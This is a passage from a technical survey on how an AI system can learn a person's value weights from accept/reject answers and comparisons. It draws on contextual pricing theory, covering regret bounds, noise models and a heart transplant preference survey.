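The longest vectors in this cube have length $\sqrt{d}$. A learner can divide all weights by $\sqrt{d}$ to fit the cube inside the unit ball, run the new algorithm there, and multiply its thresholds by $\sqrt{d}$ before posting them. Every loss grows by the same factor, so the total is at most

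$$\sqrt{d} \cdot 12\sqrt{d} = 12d.$$

This matches the lower bound for the cube up to a constant and removes the factor $\log d$ from the earlier upper bound. With a hundred features, the guarantee is 120 for the ball, where no algorithm can guarantee less than 10, and 1,200 for the cube, where no algorithm can guarantee less than 100.

Whether the ball or the cube better models a person's values depends on what a longer description adds. If an assistant splits "comfort" into legroom, noise and food, the new weights divide an existing concern, and the ball is a reasonable model. If it also starts to describe each trip's carbon emissions, the traveller may care about those as much as about anything else, without caring less about the other features. The cube fits this case better, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of features.

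Stronger limits on the weights can help far more. Sakaue's general bound depends on a measure of the average width of the set of possible weight vectors. That measure is of order $\sqrt{d}$ for the unit ball but only $\log(d+1)$ for weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. If the assistant could assume that the traveller divides a fixed amount of concern among the features, its total absolute loss would grow only logarithmically with the number of features.

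The upper and lower bounds for pricing loss still don't match. In the unit ball, showing one feature at a time forces a pricing loss of order $\sqrt{d} \log\log T$ when $T$ is large, because each weight in that argument is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best upper bound in these papers is Liu and colleagues' $O(d \log\log T + d \log d)$. The table lists the main guarantees for honest answers and a fixed $\theta$, with $\theta$ and the contexts of length at most 1.

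| Algorithm | Date | Loss | Bound on the total | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious search, one feature (Kleinberg and Leighton) | 2003 | Pricing | $O(\log\log T)$ | Constant |
| EllipsoidPricing (Cohen and colleagues) | 2016 | Pricing | $O(d^2 \log(T/d))$ | $O(d^2)$ |
| Projected Volume (Lobel and colleagues) | 2016 | ε-ball | $O(d \log(d/\varepsilon))$ | Polynomial, but impractical |
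| Intrinsic volumes (Paes Leme and Schneider) | 2018 | Absolute | $O(d^4)$ | Polynomial, with random sampling |
| Intrinsic volumes (Paes Leme and Schneider) | 2018 | Pricing | $O(d^4 \log\log(dT))$ | Polynomial, with random sampling |
| Steiner potential (Liu and colleagues) | 2020 | Absolute | $O(d \log d)$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
| Steiner potential (Liu and colleagues) | 2020 | Pricing | $O(d \log\log T + d \log d)$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ |
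| Trace-square-root potential (Cosson and colleagues) | November 2026 | Absolute | $12\sqrt{d}$, on average over coin tosses | $O(d^2)$ |

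## How many questions it takes to learn a person's values

All the guarantees in that table apply to a learner that sets the threshold while someone else picks the item. An AI system trying to learn a person's values may control more or less than that. The number of questions it needs depends on how much it controls at least as much as on the algorithm.

### What the learner gets to choose

The worst-case bounds from the pricing literature apply to a learner that controls only the threshold, as a seller does, but such a learner may never find $\theta$.

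A survey designer controls both the item and the threshold, so the learner can bisect each weight separately and find $\theta$ itself. The guarantee then covers every later proposal, including new combinations of features. Wrong guesses waste only time, because the trips in a survey are imaginary. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that some adaptive forms of conjoint analysis cut a space of possible weights, much as the pricing algorithms do.

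Many AI systems can choose what to propose but not the threshold for acceptance. For example, a programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggested change if its value, $\theta \cdot x$, is at least some private threshold $b$, such as the trouble of reviewing it. The assistant can sometimes change the size of the proposal. If half of a change is worth half as much, a yes to the half means that the whole is worth at least $2b$. But any change worth less than $b$ gets a no, which doesn't show how much less it is worth. To learn more about its value, the assistant has to combine the change with one the programmer already likes and see whether they accept the combination.

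It therefore needs an acceptable proposal to start from, which can be hard to find. If the bar is 0.9 and both $\theta$ and the proposals have length 1, the programmer accepts only proposals within 26 degrees of $\theta$. With ten features, each refusal rules out about one in 12,500 of the possible directions, so the assistant may need 12,500 attempts to get its first yes. The cutting-plane guarantees fail here because the assistant can't place a cut near the centre of its knowledge set.

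A system that learns from a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't choose the proposal or the bar. Each honest rating still gives a valid cut if the bar is known, but a million ratings of obviously good replies may remove almost nothing, so there is no worst-case limit on the loss. Statistical learning theory gives a weaker guarantee if future replies come from the same source as the logged ones. A number of ratings roughly proportional to $d$ is then enough to predict most future ratings, though the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of reply.

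### Comparisons do not reveal the scale

Instead of asking for approval, a system can show two options and ask which is better. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\theta \cdot (x - y) \ge 0.$$

Asking a person to compare $x$ and $y$ is the pricing question for the context $x - y$ with the threshold fixed at zero, so every cut passes through the origin and keeps or removes whole rays. If $\theta$ is consistent with the answers, so are $2\theta$ and $\theta/10$, however many comparisons the person makes.

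For example, a traveller with weights $(0.6, 0.3)$ and one with weights $(0.2, 0.1)$ will always make the same choice between two trips at the same price. But a trip worth 660 dollars to the first is worth only 220 to the second. An assistant that has seen only these choices can work out which trip to recommend, but not whether to spend 500 dollars on it.

The solution is to include something of known value in the options. "This trip for 500 dollars, or no trip" is also a comparison, but it reveals the scale because the value of 500 dollars is known. A posted price is a question of this kind. In the repeated inverse reinforcement learning of Amin and colleagues, the known reward for each task serves the same purpose as money. The agent learns how large the person's hidden concerns are by seeing how the person trades them off against that reward.

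### Budgets for ten features and for a thousand

Suppose $\theta$ has length at most 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, or 10 dollars in the travel example. A misjudgement is a round in which the threshold is off by more than the tolerance. The table gives approximate worst-case figures for honest answers. The lower bound in the first row leaves out constant factors and uses logarithms to base 2.

| Guarantee | 10 features | 1,000 features |
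|---|---|---|
| Misjudgements that no learner can avoid, $d \log_2(1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}))$ | 50 | 1,700 |
| Most exploring questions, EllipsoidPricing | 2,000 | 29 million |
| Most misjudgements on average, Cosson and colleagues | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| Most misjudgements, Sakaue | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| All questions in a survey that bisects each weight | 90 | 12,000 |

A person who answers ten questions a day would get through 2,000 in under seven months, but 29 million would take about 8,000 years. With a thousand features, the ellipsoid bound is therefore too large to guarantee that anyone's values could be learned within their lifetime. The bound from Cosson and colleagues reduces the time to about ten years.

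With ten features, the ellipsoid method has a better guarantee because its bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, while the bounds from Cosson and colleagues and from Sakaue grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Sakaue's bounds are higher than those of Cosson and colleagues, but they hold in every run, not just on average.

The survey has to find each weight to within $0.01/\sqrt{d}$, so that the errors can't add up to more than 0.01 for any context of length 1. That takes nine questions per weight with ten features and twelve with a thousand. Unlike the figures in the other rows, the survey's figure counts every question, and at the end the learner knows $\theta$. However, the person has to judge artificial cases, such as a trip that adds comfort and changes nothing else.

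### What structure saves

These budgets all assume that value is linear in the features. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. A learner that knows only that more of any feature is never worse may need a number of yes or no answers exponential in $d$ to find the outcome with the highest total value for two people. This holds even if the learner is allowed to fail one time in three.

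Assumptions stronger than linearity reduce the budget. The simplest is sparsity, where only $s$ of the $d$ features matter and the learner doesn't know which. Liu and colleagues prove that the total absolute loss is then $O(s^2 \log^2 d)$. If three features out of a thousand matter, this bound is about 430, compared with 6,900 for their general bound of $O(d \log d)$, ignoring constants.

The sparse result follows from a theorem about a much wider range of values. Take all the value functions that a person might have, and make a finite list such that each of them is within $\varepsilon$ of some entry for every context. If the shortest such list has $N_\varepsilon$ entries, the covering dimension is

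$$D = \sup_{0 < \varepsilon \le 1/2} \frac{\log N_\varepsilon}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For linear functions of $d$ features, $D$ is of order $d$. If only $s$ of the features matter, $D$ is of order $s \log d$, where the $\log d$ factor comes from having to find out which ones matter.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps several lists, some much finer than others, and deletes the entries that an answer clearly contradicts. In each round it finds the median value that one of the fine lists gives for the current item, then uses a coin toss to set the question's value slightly above or slightly below that median. If the median is far from the true value, the answer has at least an even chance of halving that list. If the median is close, the loss is tiny, and the answer has at least an even chance of deleting an entry from a coarser list. Each list can shrink only so far, which limits the total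 absolute loss to $O(D^2)$.

The theorem doesn't require linear values. For example, a tourist with time for only one museum values a city pass as much as the best museum on it. The value vectors consistent with the tourist's answers may not form a convex set, so the ellipsoid and centroid methods don't apply. The covering dimension is still of order $d$, which gives a bound of $O(d^2)$.

Sakaue's general bound is now much lower for sparse linear values. If $\theta$ has length at most 1 and only $s$ nonzero weights, the absolute values of its weights add up to at most $\sqrt{s}$. For such vectors, the bound on total absolute loss is of order $\sqrt{s}\,\log(d+1)$. With three relevant features out of a thousand, this is about 12, again ignoring constants.

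Sparsity helps a seller much less. Liu and colleagues prove that the pricing loss can reach order $\sqrt{d}$ even if only one feature matters. In their example, each item has a large amount of one feature and a little of every other. With a thousand features, and money again in units of 1,000 dollars, the item with a large amount of the feature that matters is worth about 707 dollars and every other item about 22. A seller that asks more than 22 dollars fails to sell about 500 items on average before it finds the valuable one, which costs it about 11,000 dollars. A seller that always asks 22 dollars sells every item but never learns which one is valuable, so it loses about 685 dollars each time that item comes up.

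### When the person shows the best option

A learner can also get more information from each answer. Suppose an assistant lists several trips and recommends one, and the traveller books the one they like best. Computer scientists study this problem as contextual recommendation or online inverse optimisation.

Three trips have the same price and contexts $(0.8, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$. An assistant that estimates the weights as $(0.4, 0.4)$ recommends the last one. The traveller's true weights are $(0.6, 0.3)$, so they book the first, which is worth 480 dollars to them, compared with 390 for the recommended trip. This booking provides two comparisons, because the traveller preferred the first trip to each of the others. Together, the comparisons imply that if the traveller likes comfort at all, their weight on hours is at least 5/3 times their weight on comfort; the true ratio is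 2. The assistant can't infer the scale of the weights from this booking, since all three trips cost the same.

Unlike a seller after a sale, the assistant also finds out when its recommendation was wrong, so it can simply recommend what looks best and correct its estimate whenever the traveller books something else. Building on work by Anupam Gupta and colleagues, Sakaue proves that if the traveller always picks the best option, the recommendations fall short of the traveller's own choices by a total of $O(\sqrt{d})$, however many options each list contains. If the traveller sometimes picks a worse option, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the value they give up.

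The best bound on the absolute loss from yes or no answers is also of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the richer answers don't improve the worst case for this loss. Their practical advantage is that the assistant never has to name a price, and a poor recommendation does little harm because the traveller takes the better trip anyway.

Amin and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the questions can matter more than getting richer answers. If their agent can choose the tasks, it finds every weight to within $\varepsilon$ after $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of features. Seven demonstrations are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. In each one, the agent attaches a known bonus or penalty to each of many situations, and the person shows which situations they would stay in and which they would leave for a neutral one. The agent can then halve the range of possible values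 for every weight at once. The person's work still grows with the number of features, because seven demonstrations covering a thousand weights contain 7,000 choices.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the agent acts as if the centre of its ellipsoid were $\theta$, and whenever it falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, the person's demonstration cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. The number of such mistakes is at most

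$$2d(d+1) \ln \frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon} = O\!\left(d^2 \log \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where each weight lies between −1 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 1,600 mistakes for ten features and 19 million for a thousand. Amin and colleagues also prove that order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes are unavoidable, again because the tasks may involve one feature at a time.

The bound also assumes that a demonstration shows the person's average behaviour. If each demonstration is a single run that depends partly on chance, the agent has to combine a batch of them before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 at this tolerance.

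Demonstrations in one setting may not reveal everything a person cares about. If every way of cooking a meal in some kitchen used the same amount of electricity, no demonstration there could show how much the cook cares about electricity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the setting. In a robotics laboratory, for example, it is easy to change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The algorithm first cycles through all the available settings, then requests demonstrations in those that should be most informative about the reward weights that are still uncertain. In the experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory assumes that the reward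 is linear in known features and that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts.

### Cutting a space of neural networks

Sometimes nobody can write down the relevant features. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a person's values as a neural network that scores a robot's movements. Each comparison between two movements still rules out some networks, but the boundary between those and the remaining networks is curved.

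The algorithm can't describe the remaining set exactly, so it works with a sample of 16 networks that fit the answers so far. It looks for pairs of movements on which these networks give clearly different answers, and asks the person to answer questions on ten such pairs at a time. A network gets one vote for each of the person's answers it matches, and the algorithm rejects networks with too few votes. If the person may have made mistakes, the algorithm requires fewer votes.

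Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed when answers are honest. The bound grows only logarithmically as the permitted share of wrong predictions falls, but it is also proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of functions is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of adjustable weights, so the bound is enormous even for a small network. It also assumes that comparisons are drawn at random from a fixed source, so it doesn't cover an unfamiliar kind of movement.

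The method did well on six simulated robot tasks. On a walking task, a robot with the true reward scored 473. The method scored 459 with honest answers and 417 when 30% of the answers were false, while a standard method scored 444 and 277. A computer program gave all the answers according to a known reward, so the tests don't show how many comparisons a real person would have to make.

### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

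Zilberstein and colleagues surveyed people about what the United States should aim for when it allocates donor hearts. They asked participants to compare results for the whole system, whereas other studies have asked which of two patients should come first. In one question, the second option offered 10.4 years of life gained per donor instead of 9.7, and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. It also meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

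Each option had six features: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, the transplant rates for socially and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. The algorithm searched for six non-negative weights, one for each feature. By convention the weights add up to 1, because the comparisons can't determine their overall scale.

The work began with a cutting-plane method that uses the analytic centre of the remaining possible weights, a point chosen to be well away from all the cuts. The method then constructs two options that would be equally good if the centre were the true weights, and that differ in the direction where the weights seem least certain. It is fast in practice but can stall before it reaches the required accuracy.

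If 30 questions weren't enough, the algorithm switched to sieving. It made a list of millions of possible options, scaled so that each had length 1. Among all options of that length, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. In each round, the algorithm asks for enough comparisons to rank a small random sample, then works out which other options can't beat the winner. This removes at least half of the list on average. The expected number of comparisons is at most of order

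$$d^2 \log^2(1/\varepsilon)\, \log(d \log(1/\varepsilon)),$$

while any method needs at least order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed between 17 and 74 comparisons to reach a tolerance of 0.05, with an average of 39.8. For six features and this tolerance, $d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 26, and the worst-case bound for EllipsoidPricing is about 570. A learner that designs its own questions can therefore come close to the theoretical minimum, at least for a short list of features. But the results exclude people who gave up, after 8.3 questions on average, so even 40 questions may be too many for some people.

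On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and 0.04 to distance. Averaging the weights counts everyone equally, including people who hardly care about the outcome, because comparisons don't show how strongly anyone feels. In a simulation based on real cases from April to December 2019, an allocation policy trained on the average weights achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current rules.

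Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" responses. If the participants had answered honestly from fixed linear values, weights this accurate should have failed only when the two options were almost equal. Most of the failures were fairly close calls. Without the "too close to call" responses, accuracy rises from 80.0% to 93.6% if a prediction also counts as correct whenever the learned values of the two options differ by no more than 0.1. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the linear weights predicted 82.3% of the test answers, while language models, which are more flexible and were also given the explanations, predicted at most 79.2%. The remaining errors may come from people wavering between similar options, or from values that six fixed weights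 can't express, but ten test questions per person are too few to distinguish these causes.

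## Random errors in the answers

Most of the algorithms so far discard every value vector that contradicts an answer. This is safe only if every answer is correct. People misclick, misread and waver, and a single wrong answer can make these algorithms permanently discard the true value vector.

### One wrong click

The travel assistant's first question is whether it may book the trip $(0.8, 0.6)$ at no extra cost. The trip is worth 660 dollars to the traveller. If the traveller means yes but clicks no, the assistant keeps the half of the disc in which the trip is worth zero dollars or less and discards the half that contains the true weights, $(0.6, 0.3)$. Later cuts only remove vectors, so they cannot restore the true weights.

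If the same trip comes up again, the assistant offers the traveller 500 dollars to take it, then 250, then 125. The traveller accepts each time. Every yes fits what the assistant already believes, and its estimate settles at zero, 660 dollars too low.

The false no also distorts what the assistant infers from other trips. Suppose the next two trips each save ten hours and change nothing else. With midpoint asks, the traveller's honest answers show that the weight on hours is at least 0.2. Together with the false no, this implies that the weight on comfort is at most −0.27. The assistant concludes that the traveller would have to be paid about 270 dollars to accept a full step up in comfort, when that step is actually worth 300 dollars to them.

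Nothing alerts the assistant to a false no. A midpoint lies inside the range that the knowledge set allows, so neither answer can empty the set. A false yes is easier to notice, because it makes the assistant overestimate the trip's value, and the traveller eventually refuses a price that should have been safe.

The ellipsoid method gives a little protection, since rounding up restores some of the discarded vectors. After the false no, the smallest ellipse around the remaining half-disc allows values of up to 333 dollars for this trip, which is still only half the true value. Even if only one answer in a hundred is false, the 56 exploring questions the method may need for two features will include at least one false answer 43% of the time.

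### Noise in the value and noise in the answer

Researchers model random errors in two ways. With valuation noise, the value itself varies from round to round:

$$v_t = \theta \cdot x_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random amount that averages zero. The traveller might be tired one day and short of money the next, and answers honestly according to that day's value. With flip noise, the value stays at $\theta \cdot x_t$, but with probability $p$ the answer comes out reversed, as with a misclick.

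The two kinds of noise differ in when they cause errors. The table gives the chance that the traveller refuses the 660-dollar trip, first under normally distributed valuation noise with a standard deviation of 100 dollars, then under flip noise of 10%.

| Ask | Refusals with valuation noise | Refusals with flip noise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 dollars | 0.02% | 10% |
| 560 dollars | 16% | 10% |
| 650 dollars | 46% | 10% |

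Valuation noise rarely changes the answer to an easy question but makes the answer to a close one almost random. Flip noise is equally likely to change the answer to any question. Both are random, so neither covers errors that an opponent places where they do the most harm, or that a buyer makes on purpose.

### A safety margin around each cut

Cohen and colleagues adapt their ellipsoid method to valuation noise by cutting less. Their algorithm, ShallowPricing, needs to know $\sigma$, a measure of how large the noise tends to be (for normal noise, the standard deviation). It sets a margin of

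$$\delta = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \ln T,$$

which is wide enough that, with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, the noise stays within it in all $T$ rounds. After a yes to a price $p$, the learner concludes only that $\theta \cdot x$ is at least $p - \delta$. After a no, it concludes that $\theta \cdot x$ is at most $p + \delta$. When it stops exploring and wants a certain sale, it charges $\delta$ less than the lowest value it considers possible.

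These shallow cuts remove less than half of the ellipsoid. To make sure they still remove enough, the learner explores only when the range of possible values is wider than $4d\delta$. The proof then works as before, but the limit on exploring questions is ten times as high for the same tolerance.

A seller that discounts ordinary sales by $\delta$ gives up that amount in almost every round and loses about $T\delta$ in total, so $\delta$ has to shrink like $1/T$ for the regret to stay logarithmic. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep their original guarantee only if $\sigma$ is of order $Rd/(T \ln T)$. With two features and $R = 1$, the condition on the margin allows noise of about five cents for a thousand trips, and a few thousandths of a cent for a million.

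With a realistic amount of noise, the margin is too large for the assistant ever to ask an informative question. If $\sigma$ is 100 dollars and there are a thousand trips, $\delta$ is 977 dollars. The assistant would then explore only if a trip's possible values spanned more than 7,800 dollars, but at the start they span only 2,000.

For larger noise, Cohen and colleagues combine ShallowPricing with EXP4, the slow general-purpose algorithm from their simulations. The combined algorithm, EllipsoidEXP4, first uses shallow cuts to narrow the range of sensible prices, then uses EXP4 to learn from experience which of the remaining prices earn most. Narrowing the range helps because EXP4's regret depends on how many prices it chooses between. Ignoring the number of features and logarithmic factors, EllipsoidEXP4's regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ when the noise has a constant size, $\sqrt{T}$ when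 $\sigma$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and $T^{4/9}$ when $\sigma$ is about $T^{-2/3}$. For a million rounds, these come to 10,000, 1,000 and 464, with noise of about one dollar in the second case and about ten cents in the third.

### What the seller knows about the noise

The regret in these results is relative to a seller who knows $\theta$ and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise in any given round. Every algorithm loses a roughly constant amount per round against the earlier benchmark, a seller who knows each buyer's exact value, because nobody can predict the noise.

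Such a seller usually doesn't charge $\theta \cdot x$. If the trip is worth 660 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 100, a price of 660 sells half the time and earns 330 dollars on average. The best price is about 530 dollars, which sells 90% of the time and earns about 479. Even at that price, the seller earns 181 dollars a trip less than one who could see each day's value.

Cohen and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Leighton with a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for random valuations, which holds even with a single feature. *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an algorithm with $O(d \log T)$ regret for contexts in any order and noise of constant size. This doesn't contradict the lower bound because Xu and Wang's seller knows the exact distribution of the noise. That distribution must also satisfy a regularity condition, which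 normal and logistic noise both meet.

Their algorithm keeps one estimate of $\theta$ and always charges the price that would be best if the estimate were right. After each answer, it adjusts the estimate towards vectors that make the answer more likely. It never has to explore on purpose, because noise makes buyers sometimes refuse even the best price, and the frequency of refusals shows how far the price is below the average value. If buyers refuse 530 dollars 10% of the time and the standard deviation of the noise is 100 dollars, the average must be about 660 dollars. Without noise, buyers would always accept a safe price, and the seller would learn nothing from their answers.

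That inference fails if the seller doesn't know the standard deviation, and Xu and Wang prove that the regret is then at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. The bound holds even if the seller knows that the noise is normal, knows $\theta$, and sells the same item every time. For example, if the standard deviation is 527 dollars, the best price for the 660-dollar trip is 660 dollars. But half of all buyers accept that price regardless of the standard deviation, so the seller has to charge worse prices to find out that it is the best.

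The seller may not even know whether demand changes smoothly with price. If many buyers have a budget of exactly 500 dollars, for example, demand drops sharply just above that price. *Optimal Contextual Pricing under Agnostic Non-Lipschitz Demand* (Xu and Wang, May 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for noise of any shape within known limits. No algorithm can achieve a lower power of $T$ in this setting. Xu and Wang's 2022 algorithm guaranteed only $T^{3/4}$, but it worked for contexts in any order. The new one needs random contexts that vary enough in every direction for the seller to learn all of $\theta$.

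The new algorithm starts by charging random prices, and this step works for learning values as well as for revenue. Suppose every value lies between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and the assistant picks its ask uniformly from that range. The traveller accepts an ask for the 660-dollar trip with probability 66%. If the assistant counts each yes as 1,000 and each no as 0, the average is 660, whatever the shape of the valuation noise. Ordinary linear regression on these numbers can then estimate $\theta$. With flip noise of 10%, however, the average would be 628, so the assistant has to know which kind of noise is present.

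The table sets these rates side by side, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants, the number of features and the smaller logarithmic factors.

| What the seller knows about valuation noise | Contexts | Regret | With a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | Any order | $\log\log T$ | 3 |
| Its exact distribution | Any order | $\log T$ | 14 |
| It is normal, with unknown spread | Always the same | At least $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
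| Only its limits | Random and varied | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

The first row measures loss against the buyer's exact value and the others measure it against the best price under noise, so the first row's losses are not directly comparable with the rest. The rows still show how much a seller gains from knowing the noise. A designer who models a person's answers rarely knows the noise in advance, and would have to estimate its spread from the same answers used to learn the person's values.

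### Weighing vectors instead of discarding them

Flip noise leads to a different theory because the target threshold is still $\theta \cdot x$. Xu and Wang stress that results for one kind of noise therefore don't carry over to the other.

Liu and colleagues handle flips by giving each candidate vector a weight. The learner starts with a fine grid of candidates, all weighted equally, and in each round:

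1. It computes the item's value under every candidate and finds the weighted median.
2. It posts the median, shifted by a tiny random amount.
3. It multiplies the weight of each candidate that contradicts the answer by $p'$, and of each that agrees by $1 - p'$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The number $p'$ lies between the true flip probability $p$ and one half, so the learner treats the answers as slightly less reliable than they are.

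Suppose $p' = 0.2$ and the traveller clicks no by mistake on the first question. The candidates on the wrong side of the cut now hold 80% of the weight and those on the right side hold 20%. One correct answer to the same question would return the weights to 50–50, whereas a learner that makes exact cuts could never recover from the mistake.

The proof tracks the weight $w$ of the candidate closest to $\theta$. Whenever the median is clearly wrong, the random shift gives at least an even chance that half or more of the total weight is on the wrong side of the threshold. Because the answer is more likely to be true than false, $1/w$ then falls by a constant factor on average. Since $1/w$ starts at no more than about $T^{2d}$ and can't fall below 1, there are only about $d \log T$ such rounds. The expected total loss is $O(d \log T)$, or $O(d \log T / \kappa^2)$ when $\kappa = 1 - 2p$ is small.

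For linear values and the absolute loss, Liu and colleagues also remove the dependence on $T$. They keep a separate set of weights for each level of precision. If two candidates lie on a line through $\theta$, both on the same side of $\theta$, any cut that separates them leaves the nearer one on $\theta$'s side of the cut, so a true answer always favours the nearer one. Over many rounds, the weight gathers around $\theta$.

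The resulting bound is $O(d^{25})$. With ten features, and ignoring constants, this is smaller than $d \log T$ only if the number of rounds has more than $10^{23}$ digits. The result matters because it showed that a finite total is possible. Liu and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm could also keep the total within some power of $d$.

### The cost of unreliable answers

Sakaue answered that question in November 2026 with a fast algorithm whose expected total absolute loss is of order

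$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\kappa^2}$$

when $\theta$ and the contexts have length at most 1. The learner doesn't need to know $\kappa$.

The algorithm runs several learners side by side, each with its own estimate of $\theta$. It takes a weighted average $w$ of their estimates and posts $w \cdot x$. A yes moves each learner's estimate towards $x$ and a no moves it away. A learner takes smaller steps in a direction as answers accumulate there. If its estimate has since moved a long way in that direction, it undoes part of this reduction, so early answers can't leave the estimate stuck in the wrong place.

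Let $A$ be the expected total loss. On average, an answer pulls the estimate in the right direction with a strength of at least $\kappa$ times the current error. The algorithm's general guarantee limits how much pull there can be in total, and only flipped answers can raise the limit. Up to constants, this gives

$$\kappa A \le \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{\sqrt{d}\, A},$$

and solving for $A$ gives $\sqrt{d}/\kappa^2$.

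No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Sakaue's opponent again sets each weight to $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ at random with equal probability, but shows each feature alone for about $1/(16\kappa^2)$ rounds. This gives the learner too few answers to determine the weight's sign reliably, just as a few tosses can't reveal a slight bias in a coin. The learner therefore loses about $1/\sqrt{d}$ per round on every feature.

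| Share of false answers | $\kappa$ | $1/\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Occasional errors therefore add relatively little to the time needed. If learning from error-free answers took ten years of questions and the constants stayed the same, it would take about 16 years with an error rate of 10%, about 62 years at 30%, and a thousand years at 45%. Someone with a 45% error rate is still right more often than wrong, but a learner couldn't learn their values from these answers within a lifetime.

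### Close calls

Sakaue's theorem requires each answer to be correct with probability at least $(1+\kappa)/2$, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds and how close the threshold is to the true value. The only exception is an exact tie, where either answer counts as correct. This is a strong condition for a person to meet. Someone who always overlooks the baggage fee will misjudge the same trips every time, so repeating the question won't correct the error.

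The more general problem is that people find it hardest to choose between options they value almost equally, as the failed predictions in the heart transplant survey suggest.

A learner that chooses questions to halve its uncertainty will ask people to compare options they can't tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to move its arm. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible, asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would rule out half of the range if the answer were perfect, but no one can tell those two speeds apart.

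With prices, the difficulty comes later in the search. Suppose a trip could be worth anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars, all equally likely, and the traveller's answers are unreliable when the price is within 100 dollars of the true value. The first midpoint, 500 dollars, has only a 20% chance of being that close, but every midpoint is that close once the range has shrunk to 200 dollars.

If a person's uncertainty works like valuation noise, no fixed $\kappa$ satisfies Sakaue's condition. When the noise has a standard deviation of 100 dollars and the ask is 10 dollars below the true value, the person answers correctly 54% of the time, which makes $1/\kappa^2$ about 160. At a distance of one dollar, $1/\kappa^2$ is about 16,000. It grows without limit as the ask approaches the true value, so the theorem gives no bound.

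In practice these errors do limited damage, because a wrong answer to a close question causes little loss. With one feature, an efficient learner that asks near its current estimate is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ on average after $n$ answers. For the same traveller, that is 10 dollars after a hundred answers and one dollar after ten thousand. The total loss over ten thousand trips is about 20,000 dollars. It keeps growing with $\sqrt{T}$, so it is no longer bounded, but the loss per trip soon becomes trivial.

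A system that designs its own questions can avoid many close calls. Bıyık and colleagues have the robot choose the question with the largest information gain, which is

$$\text{the robot's uncertainty about the answer} \; - \; \text{the person's own expected uncertainty}.$$

The information gain is highest when the robot can't guess the answer and the person is sure of it. If two options are identical, neither the robot nor the person can predict the choice, so the gain is zero. The robot stops when no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering. In simulations, the robot learned faster when it chose questions by information gain than when it used the usual rule, which tries to remove as much volume as possible. Users also found the questions easier.

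### Estimating error rates from agreement

A designer can't observe $\kappa$ directly, because nobody else knows the person's true values. One indirect measure is how often two people give the same answer. If they share the same $\theta$ and make independent errors with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a = (1-p)^2 + p^2 = \frac{1 + \kappa^2}{2}.$$

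The errors therefore multiply the loss by $1/\kappa^2 = 1/(2a - 1)$. At 75% agreement, the error rate would be about 15% and the loss would double. At 60%, the error rate would be about 28% and the loss would be five times as large.

These conversions are easy to misuse. The formula overstates the errors of people rating an AI system's outputs when they disagree because they want different things, and understates those errors when they all make the same mistake. Asking one person the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer, removes the first problem but not the second.

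An average also doesn't show which questions people get wrong. Agreement of 75% could mean that people make mistakes 15% of the time on every question, but it could equally mean that they never err on half of the questions and answer the rest at random. Sakaue's guarantee covers only the first case, where the remedy is to collect more answers. The second case requires better questions. A designer would have to measure agreement separately for easy and close questions to tell the two cases apart.

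## Answers that no single fixed set of values explains

The guarantees for random errors require every answer to be more likely right than wrong. Suppose a child picks up the traveller's phone and refuses fifty trips in a row. Those answers have nothing to do with the traveller's values, and no error rate describes them. Honest answers may also not fit a single θ, because a couple might share the account or the traveller might care more about comfort than they did a year ago.

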